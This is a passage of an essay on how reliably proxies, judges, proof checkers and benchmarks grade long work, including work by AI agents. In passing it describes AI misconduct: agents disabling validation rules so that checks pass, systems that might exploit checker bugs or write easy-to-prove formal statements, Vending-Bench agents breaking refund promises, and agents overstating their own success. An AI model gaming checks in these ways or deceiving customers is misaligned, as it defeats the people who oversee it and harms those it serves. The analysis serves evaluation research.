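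*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives conditions that together rule out the paradox. Better proxy values must go with better outcomes, and the treatment must shift the whole range of proxy values in the right direction. Among people with the same proxy value, those who had the treatment must also do at least as well as those who didn't. The drug in the table fails this last condition because 9% of patients with few extra beats die with it and 4% die without it, a difference that nobody could discover from the proxy alone.

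Outright reversals may be uncommon, at least in some fields. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts mostly agreed that the short-run and long-run effects of a change to a platform rarely have opposite signs. At Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments.

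But the experts also listed exceptions, especially changes that affect the quality of content. Facebook switched off some of its quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Waiting a month instead of a week would still have led to the wrong verdict.

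### What Prentice asked of a proxy

In the same year that CAST's first results appeared, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required that a test for any effect of the treatment on the proxy also be a valid test for any effect on the true outcome. To make this usable, he turned it into a condition on rates:

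λ(*t*; *S*, *x*) = λ(*t*; *S*).

Here λ is the rate at which the true outcome, such as death, occurs at time *t*, *S* is the history of the proxy up to then, and *x* is the treatment. The equation means that once we know a patient's proxy history, knowing their treatment doesn't help us predict their risk any better. The proxy must also predict the outcome. The drug in the table fails the criterion because, among patients with the same heartbeats, risk still depends on whether they took it.

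Checking the criterion requires waiting for late outcomes from patients on each treatment, which the proxy was meant to avoid. Even with those outcomes, a trial can reveal a difference in risk but can't prove there is none. Molenberghs (2002) adds that the condition on rates is equivalent to Prentice's original definition only for yes-or-no outcomes.

A successful check also applies only to the treatments the researchers compared. Prentice's example was blood pressure, which might be a good proxy for heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol.

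Setting the threshold for a pass can be difficult too. Prentice considered using diagnoses of advanced breast cancer as a proxy for deaths when comparing screening programmes. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out are rarely fatal, but narrow enough that, among women who meet it, those who had screening are as likely to die as those who didn't.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding proxies that met his criterion. He cited a large trial that changed people's blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. He suggested that the benefit of lowering a risk may take a long time to appear and may never make up for the earlier years of high risk.

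### Predicting nine years from eighteen months

A single early measurement often misses some of the ways a treatment works. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early results into one prediction of the late outcome.

Their method needs two sets of data. One comes from an experiment whose late outcomes are still unknown. The other covers people outside the experiment and contains both early results and late outcomes. Researchers use the second set to learn how early results predict the late outcome:

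index(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*],

where *Y* is the late outcome, *S* the early results and *X* each person's background. They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare the averages of the treated and untreated groups. Suppose that smaller classes raise maths scores by four points and reading scores by two. If each maths point predicts half a percentage point more pupils finishing school, and each reading point predicts one, the estimated effect is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1, or four percentage points.

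The method requires a fair experiment and two assumptions. *Surrogacy* is Prentice's criterion applied to the whole set of early results, which together must capture every way the treatment affects the late outcome. *Comparability* means that the same early results predict the same late outcome in both sets of data.

Using several early results makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that might judge a new advert by its clicks because clicks predict sales for informative adverts. If the new advert is clickbait, it gets clicks without creating interest in the product. Also measuring the time visitors spend on the shop's website would probably reduce the error.

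Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work. A randomised trial in Riverside in the late 1980s assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, with records covering nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's late outcomes and tried to predict them from the early quarters. They built the index from the records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had received training there.

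Over the full nine years, the Riverside programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The table compares two ways of estimating this effect early. The simple method assumes that the average effect so far will last.

| Quarters of early data | Simple method | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
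| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

After six quarters, the index gave an estimate close to the true nine-year effect, while the simple method's estimate was nearly twice the true effect. Riverside had encouraged people to take any job they could find, and the large early gains faded. The index could account for this fading because not everyone in the other counties who worked early on kept working.

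The estimate was accurate, but not all of its assumptions held. Athey and colleagues found no sign that surrogacy failed once they used six quarters, although their test could easily have missed an error of a percentage point. Comparability clearly failed, since people in Riverside worked about one percentage point less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early results. This may not have hurt the estimate, because a gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when we compare people inside and outside the programme.

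If we drop the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data show only that the effect lies between −18.6 and +12.4 points. If we drop the comparability assumption instead, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. The precise estimate therefore depends heavily on both assumptions, and it took nine years of records to show that they were good enough in this case.

Athey and colleagues hope researchers will build a library of indices that have proved accurate, so that later studies need not wait for long-term outcomes. Each new use would still need comparable data. A World Bank blog post gives the example of using employment records from Mexico to predict the long-term effects of a training programme in Guatemala.

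The proxy for GAIN succeeded over nine years, while the one for the heart drugs failed within ten months. The length of the delay mattered less than whether the early results captured what the treatment did. But GAIN is a single favourable case. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment on the number of adverts at the music service Pandora, in which predictions from non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

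### Professors who have seen the exam

Unlike drugs and job training programs, teachers know how their work will be measured. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) used records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy to study what happens to teachers' students later.

The academy assigns students to professors at random in required courses, so good students can't seek out good professors. Everyone in introductory calculus takes the same exam, and the professors divide the grading by question, which prevents a lenient professor from raising their own students' grades. Students must then take further courses that build on calculus, even if they specialise in the humanities.

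Carrell and West ranked the calculus professors by their effect on grades in their own course, their effect on grades in later courses, and students' ratings. The rankings by immediate and later grades correlated at −0.68. Ratings correlated at 0.36 with immediate grades and −0.31 with later ones. The professor who ranked last for later grades was seventh for immediate grades and sixth for ratings.

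The −0.68 correlation probably overstates the conflict. It compares estimates for individual professors, while the statistical model behind those estimates implies a correlation of only about −0.15, which could easily be zero. The effects are also small, since a professor one standard deviation better than average raised grades by about 5% of a standard deviation. A safer conclusion is that immediate grades didn't help identify the professors whose students did well later.

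Students of more experienced professors did worse in calculus but better in later courses. All the professors see the exam in advance, and Carrell and West suggest that the less experienced ones may teach more narrowly to it. They also mention other explanations, such as students working harder in later courses after a disappointing calculus grade.

### Checking a proxy again for each new agent

Prentice's criterion can apply to AI agents if each model counts as a different treatment. A test result should then predict the same eventual outcome whichever model did the work.

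Suppose the company has followed 200 database migrations by an older agent until the end of the quarter, and found that when the record counts matched, the invoices were nearly always correct. The older agent's typical mistake was leaving out records that the new system rejected, which the count caught. A newer agent switches off the date rule instead, so the count matches but the invoices are wrong, even though the check and the company's past data haven't changed. The studies of drugs, job training and professors didn't involve AI agents, so applying their lessons here is an inference, but recent work on AI products supports it.

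In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) asks when a company can release a change to an AI product after testing it with a judge, without an experiment on real users. Past changes are a guide only if the next one comes from the same population, an assumption Schultzberg calls the strongest in the paper. Even a proxy that meets Prentice's criterion in every past experiment may not help. If better scores led to happier users after half the changes and unhappier users after the rest, the company could not tell from the next improvement in scores which to expect.

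Even a good proxy may eliminate only a modest share of experiments. In one of Schultzberg's examples, improvements in the judge's scores explain 60% of the variation in real improvements to a customer support agent. If the company accepts a 10% risk of error, it can release 14% of changes and reject 6% on the scores alone. The other 80% still need an experiment.

A small change in the judge's accuracy between versions can also make the better one look worse. In Schultzberg's example, the judge recognises 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, so a true improvement of two percentage points looks like a loss of a quarter of a point.

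*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes checking the proxy separately for each new version. Landesberg and Narayan used a small sample of more expensive verdicts to correct a cheap judge's scores, then tested whether the correction still worked for other versions of a chatbot. It worked for three of them but overrated a deliberately unhelpful version. The expensive verdicts came from GPT-5 and were available immediately, so the study tested the effect of changing the work being graded, not the effect of delay.

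Training an agent to score well on a proxy is another reason to recheck the proxy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a proxy needs validation under the selection pressure it will guide. With the shopping chatbots, for example, ratings at purchase tracked good advice only for the chatbot that had not been trained on them. Similarly, if the company's 200 past migrations came from an agent that had never been rewarded for matching record counts, they would be weak evidence about an agent that had.

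Once a company trusts a proxy, it may also stop collecting the evidence that would show when the proxy fails. Schultzberg points out that a company that releases changes based on scores alone no longer learns how they affect users, and recommends running experiments on a random sample of those changes. The company with the database could pick 60 accepted migrations at random and follow them to the end of the quarter. If all 60 were sound, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its accepted migrations were faulty.

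That result would apply only to the agent that did the work. If the company changed agents every four months and the invoices took three months to arrive, it would learn the outcomes of only an agent's first month of migrations before replacing it. With a delay of a year, every check would concern an agent the company no longer used. A longer delay can therefore make grades harder to trust even if the proxy is no worse.

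## Long work with a result that a machine can check

A computer can grade some very long work without a proxy or a long wait. It can check every step of a mathematical proof, or run a rebuilt program and the original on the same inputs and compare the results. Grades for such work are among the most reliable available, even though AI systems have now written proofs that run to millions of lines, so grading errors do not always grow with length.

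### How a computer checks a proof

A *formal proof* spells out every step of an argument in a language that lets a computer check each step against the basic rules of logic. The most popular software for this among mathematicians is Lean, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Lean's library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can use.

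The verdict comes from Lean's *kernel*, a program that applies a fixed set of logical rules. Suppose a proof has established that "if *n* is a multiple of 4, then *n* is even" and that "*n* is a multiple of 4", and the next step concludes that *n* is even. The kernel compares the second fact with the condition in the first. Because they match, it accepts the conclusion, which later steps can use. If the second fact had been about a different number, *m*, the kernel would have rejected the step and the whole proof with it.

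The kernel makes the same comparison at step 900,000 as at step 9. In the step model used earlier, it reads every step and catches every fault, so *d* = 1. The share of passed runs that are faulty is then 1 − ((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*))ⁿ, which is zero for any number of steps. An AI system may still be less likely to write a sound proof when the proof is long, but the kernel will reject the unsound attempts.

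Until recently, the effort of writing formal proofs limited their use. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI system had written in 11 days.

### VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis

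On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both combine one product for every way of picking one entry from each row and column. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 billion billion of these products. A shortcut gives the determinant of a table that size in a few thousand operations, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

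Anthropic's proof shows that any method built from additions and multiplications needs at least *n*ᵏ operations for an *n*-by-*n* table, where *k* grows in proportion to the cube root of log *n*. Because *k* grows without limit, no fixed power of *n* is enough. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs have Lean versions, which certify them to a higher standard than journals normally require.

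Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's Lean version of the claimed proof has about 73,000 lines, and that no human mathematician had checked the accompanying 70-page paper when the company posted it. If this had been an ordinary paper, referees might have needed months to reach a verdict.

Three days earlier, Levent Alpöge had released a much longer AI-written proof, 17 million lines of Lean, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the checks as they finished that day. All 175,187 files compiled without errors. One independently written kernel accepted the full proof in 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes, on machines running dozens of processes in parallel.

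Nobody could have read 17 million lines in a day, and spot-checks would have been nearly useless, because a single false step can invalidate a proof.

### When the checker has a bug

The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. Lean accepted the proof because its kernel failed to check part of an unusual kind of definition, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel, accepted the proof too, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the bug report.

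The proof's length had little to do with this false pass. Another user, Kiran Gopinathan, reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. A proof could trigger the bug only by bypassing the part of Lean that normally prepares definitions for the kernel, so a longer proof written in the usual way would have been no more likely to trigger it. The greater danger is an AI system that looks for such bugs, perhaps because training has rewarded it for getting proofs accepted.

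Lean now comes with four additional kernels, described in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that its checking method can't accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Developers then translated it into the programming language Rust to guard against bugs in Lean's compiler. Running both versions is a good way to keep two graders from missing the same faults, because one bug is unlikely to affect both compilers.

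Longer proofs take more computing resources to check. The Riemann proof takes up more than 60 gigabytes in the form that independent kernels read, and de Moura warns that the current method doesn't scale to the billion-line libraries that some have proposed. But a checker that runs out of memory gives no verdict, which is much less harmful than a false pass.

### Proving something else

A bigger risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people think. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such claims, gives an attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would probably notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement.

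A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated the Goldbach conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The misstated version requires two primes whose sum minus the target equals 0. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0, so 3 and 3 satisfy this version for the target 20, because 6 − 20 gives 0. The proof of the misstated conjecture passed six kernel checks. In a test of 999,998 even targets, 3 and 3 added up to only one of them, the number 6.

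More kernels can't catch a wrong statement, because each would correctly verify the proof of it. A person has to read the statement. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains that Mathlib already contained a short statement that experts had vetted, and that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's proof established exactly that statement. The people certifying the result had to understand only a tiny part of what the computer checked.

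Other statements take much more reading because they depend on definitions that Mathlib lacks. Xena gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal version means, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that an AI system proved it, since most misstatements of a true theorem would be false. That evidence would be weaker if the system had written the statement itself and had been rewarded in training for any accepted proof, because it might have learned to write statements that are easy to prove. Settling the statement before the system starts work prevents this.

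Sometimes the formal statement covers only part of what the paper claims. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and finds that in about 38 cases, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but someone who took the presence of Lean code as a sign that the main result was verified would have been wrong in those cases.

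A correct formal theorem doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct either. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof of an OpenAI result about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. An AI system that translates a flawed argument can repair or replace it. The theorem is still proved, but a student who reads the written proof to learn why the theorem is true may learn from a faulty explanation.

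### Programs rebuilt to match an original

Few programs come with a proof that they are correct, but a rebuilt program can be checked against the original. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that METR helped develop, tests whether agents can recreate 25 existing programs without seeing their source code or using the internet. The new program's output must match the original's exactly, including on tests that the agent never sees, so memorising the visible answers isn't enough.

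One target is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The best AI versions passed all but one of the 2,001 tests, which involved a rarely used command for editing dates. In another task, an agent worked for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. Claude Opus 4.7 led the early results with 56%, but The Decoder reported that every model failed on the most complex programs.

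The strength of such a check depends on the number and choice of tests, not directly on how long the work took. If the 2,001 tests were a random sample of what users do with gotree, one failure among them would mean, with 95% confidence, that the new version fails on less than about 0.24% of uses. The same calculation would apply to a program ten times as large. But testers choose tests by hand or generate them by some rule, and larger programs have more rare combinations of features that no test covers. Testers therefore need more tests for a larger program to keep the same assurance about each feature. Adding tests usually takes much less effort than having a person read more code.

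Matching also treats the original as correct, so an agent that fixes a bug in the original will fail any test the bug affects. It doesn't measure how readable the new code is either, and poor readability was a common reason for maintainers to reject patches that had passed their tests.

A further problem is that all the target programs are open source, so models may have seen the code during training. That would make a pass a poorer guide to how the agent would handle an unfamiliar program. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt some programs that showed no sign of it and failed on others that did. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain most of the results, but it may have helped. Even if it did, the grade for the program would still be correct, since a recalled program that passes every test works as well as one the agent worked out for itself.

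Developers can use the same kind of check on their own software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude ported about 535,000 lines of Zig in 11 days. The new version should pass every test that the old one passed. However, a project's tests often reflect bugs that its developers ran into, and translating the code into another language can introduce different ones.

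Hobbyists have also used AI to recover the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, as 404 Media reported in October 2026. In the strictest form of this work, people compile the recovered code and compare the result with the original, byte by byte. This is a more complete check than any set of tests, because two identical programs behave identically in every situation. But the comparison can't show whether the recovered code resembles what the game's programmers wrote. Compiling normally discards comments and many of the names they chose, so clear code and confusing code can produce the same bytes.

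### Scoring the parts of a long task

On a hard task, an agent that nearly finishes and one that barely starts both fail. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, separate them by scoring parts of the task. Their 46 tasks include repairing a climate-data pipeline and advising on the purchase of a company. Agents take about 239 turns per run on average, usually with a limit of 90 minutes. When the agent stops, a program inspects the files and other results it has left and gives each subtask a score *r*ₖ between 0 and 1. The overall score is the weighted average

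*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ,

where the weights *w*ₖ are equal unless the designers want the final goal to count for more. A run passes if *R* is at least 0.95. Much of the score comes from hidden tests with harder inputs, such as renamed fields or missing values, so an agent can't do well by fixing only the examples it can see.

Li and colleagues tested 17 models on every task, which gave 782 runs.

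| Score | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 241 | 30.8% |
| 0.05 to 0.75 | 401 | 51.3% |
| 0.75 to 0.95 | 90 | 11.5% |
| 0.95 or higher | 50 | 6.4% |

Ten of the 17 models never achieved a perfect score, so strict grading couldn't have ranked them against each other as their average scores do. Neither Kimi K2.6 nor Grok 4.20 passed any tasks, but Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.25 and Grok 4.20 averaged 0.10. Grok 4.5 did best, passing 28.3% of tasks with an average of 0.51.

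Partial scores can also help with training. If four attempts all fail and receive 0, group relative policy optimization has no differences to learn from. Scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 would provide differences, but training on them might reinforce the wrong approach, because the attempt that scored 0.6 may have completed the easy parts in a way that makes the last part impossible.

Adding up subtask scores can also hide a serious failure. Suppose the company divides its database migration into 20 equally weighted subtasks, such as importing the customer names and preserving the renewal dates. An agent that swaps the day and month in some renewal dates might score 0 on that subtask and 1 on the other 19. It would pass with a total of 0.95, but the company would charge some customers on the wrong day. In the benchmark itself, only about half the runs that scored at least 0.95 were perfect.

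Requiring a perfect score also rejects some sound work, because false alarms add up across checks, as they did in the step model. If each of the 20 checks independently rejects 1% of sound work, 18% of sound runs will fail at least one check. Allowing one failed check lowers the share of sound runs rejected to under 2%, but it also lets through the migration with the swapped dates.

A better solution is to treat some checks as essential. One of the benchmark's tasks, moving an application to a new version of a software library, has compatibility checks that the agent must pass. The company could likewise require correct invoices and use the other subtasks only to measure progress. But it would first have to think of testing the invoices. Twenty perfect subtask scores don't show that the parts work together unless one of the checks tests the finished system.

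The subtask scores also show that some agents stop too early. In 14 runs, the agent ended its work with a score of at least 0.75 but below the passing mark, often with time to spare. Li and colleagues attribute this to poor self-checking, which would make an agent's own report of success weak evidence that it had succeeded. On one legal task, seven different models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87, which may instead mean that the instructions are unclear or one of the checks is wrong. Someone would have to read the runs to find out.

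### A year of business and a final balance

A single number can also summarise a long run exactly. In Vending-Bench, a benchmark from Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated business for a year and its grade is the final balance. Every simulated sale and purchase affects that balance, so nobody has to read a year of messages to calculate it. The year is simulated during the run, so nobody has to wait a year for the grade either.

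An exact balance can still predict the agent's next run poorly, because even a capable model's business sometimes collapses, as *The Horizon Gap* noted. Suppose an agent ends nine runs out of ten with $5,000 and the tenth with nothing. Its average is $4,500, but someone who sees only one run will estimate it at either $5,000 or zero.

More runs would give a better estimate of the average, but they wouldn't show how the agent made its money. Andon Labs has reported dishonest conduct that the final balance didn't reflect. Suppose an agent promises a customer a $3 refund and never sends it. The balance ends up $3 higher than if the agent had paid, so training on the balance would reward the lie. In a real business, the customer might complain or warn other people, and the cost might appear months later. A simulation that leaves out those reactions can run for a year without producing the delayed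 outcome that matters.

The balance measures profit in the simulation exactly, but it is an incomplete measure of whether a company should let the agent deal with customers. A judge could read the agent's messages and look for broken promises, but that would bring back the difficulties of grading a long trace.

### Does ease of checking explain what agents do well?

Formal proofs and rebuilt programs may also be unusual in how easily agents can check their own progress. Many people think agents perform best when such checks are easy. If so, success on these tasks would be a poor guide to how agents perform on other long work.

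A 2026 analysis of METR's tasks tried to test this idea. GPT-5.4 explored each task's software environment and rated about 25 properties, mostly yes or no, such as whether an agent could check its exact score any number of times and whether known methods were enough to solve the task. The analysis compared four models' success rates with the rates that METR's curves predict from task length. If a curve predicts 60% for a six-hour task and the models succeed 80% of the time, that task is easier for AI than its length suggests, and its properties might explain why.

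The three properties that had seemed most promising beforehand had small effects with wide margins of error, and one of those effects was in the wrong direction. Among the other properties, only one, whether known methods were sufficient, had a significant effect in the expected direction. That effect was barely significant, and only on one of three measures.

This is weak evidence against the idea, because METR's suite consists almost entirely of tasks that a program can score. Ease of checking may matter a great deal across all work and still explain little within such a narrow selection, just as reviewers' scores predicted less among papers a conference had already accepted. The model's ratings are also rough, because they give yes-or-no answers about properties that vary by degree. The analyst still believes that agents are much stronger at some kinds of work than others, but now doubts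 that a few simple properties can describe the pattern.

The ratings also concerned what the agent could check during its work, which can differ from what the grader can check afterwards. For example, only the grader can use MirrorCode's hidden tests. So even if ease of checking has no effect on agents' success, a proof checker's results would be no less reliable.

METR has suggested that agents do better on MirrorCode than on its own tasks because MirrorCode gives them a precise specification to check their work against, because developers already train them on similar work, or both. These explanations are hard to separate, since developers tend to train agents on work that a program can score. Researchers could try to separate them by asking agents to rebuild the same unfamiliar programs, letting half of the agents run the originals as often as they like and giving the other half only a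 written description. The same hidden tests could grade both groups.
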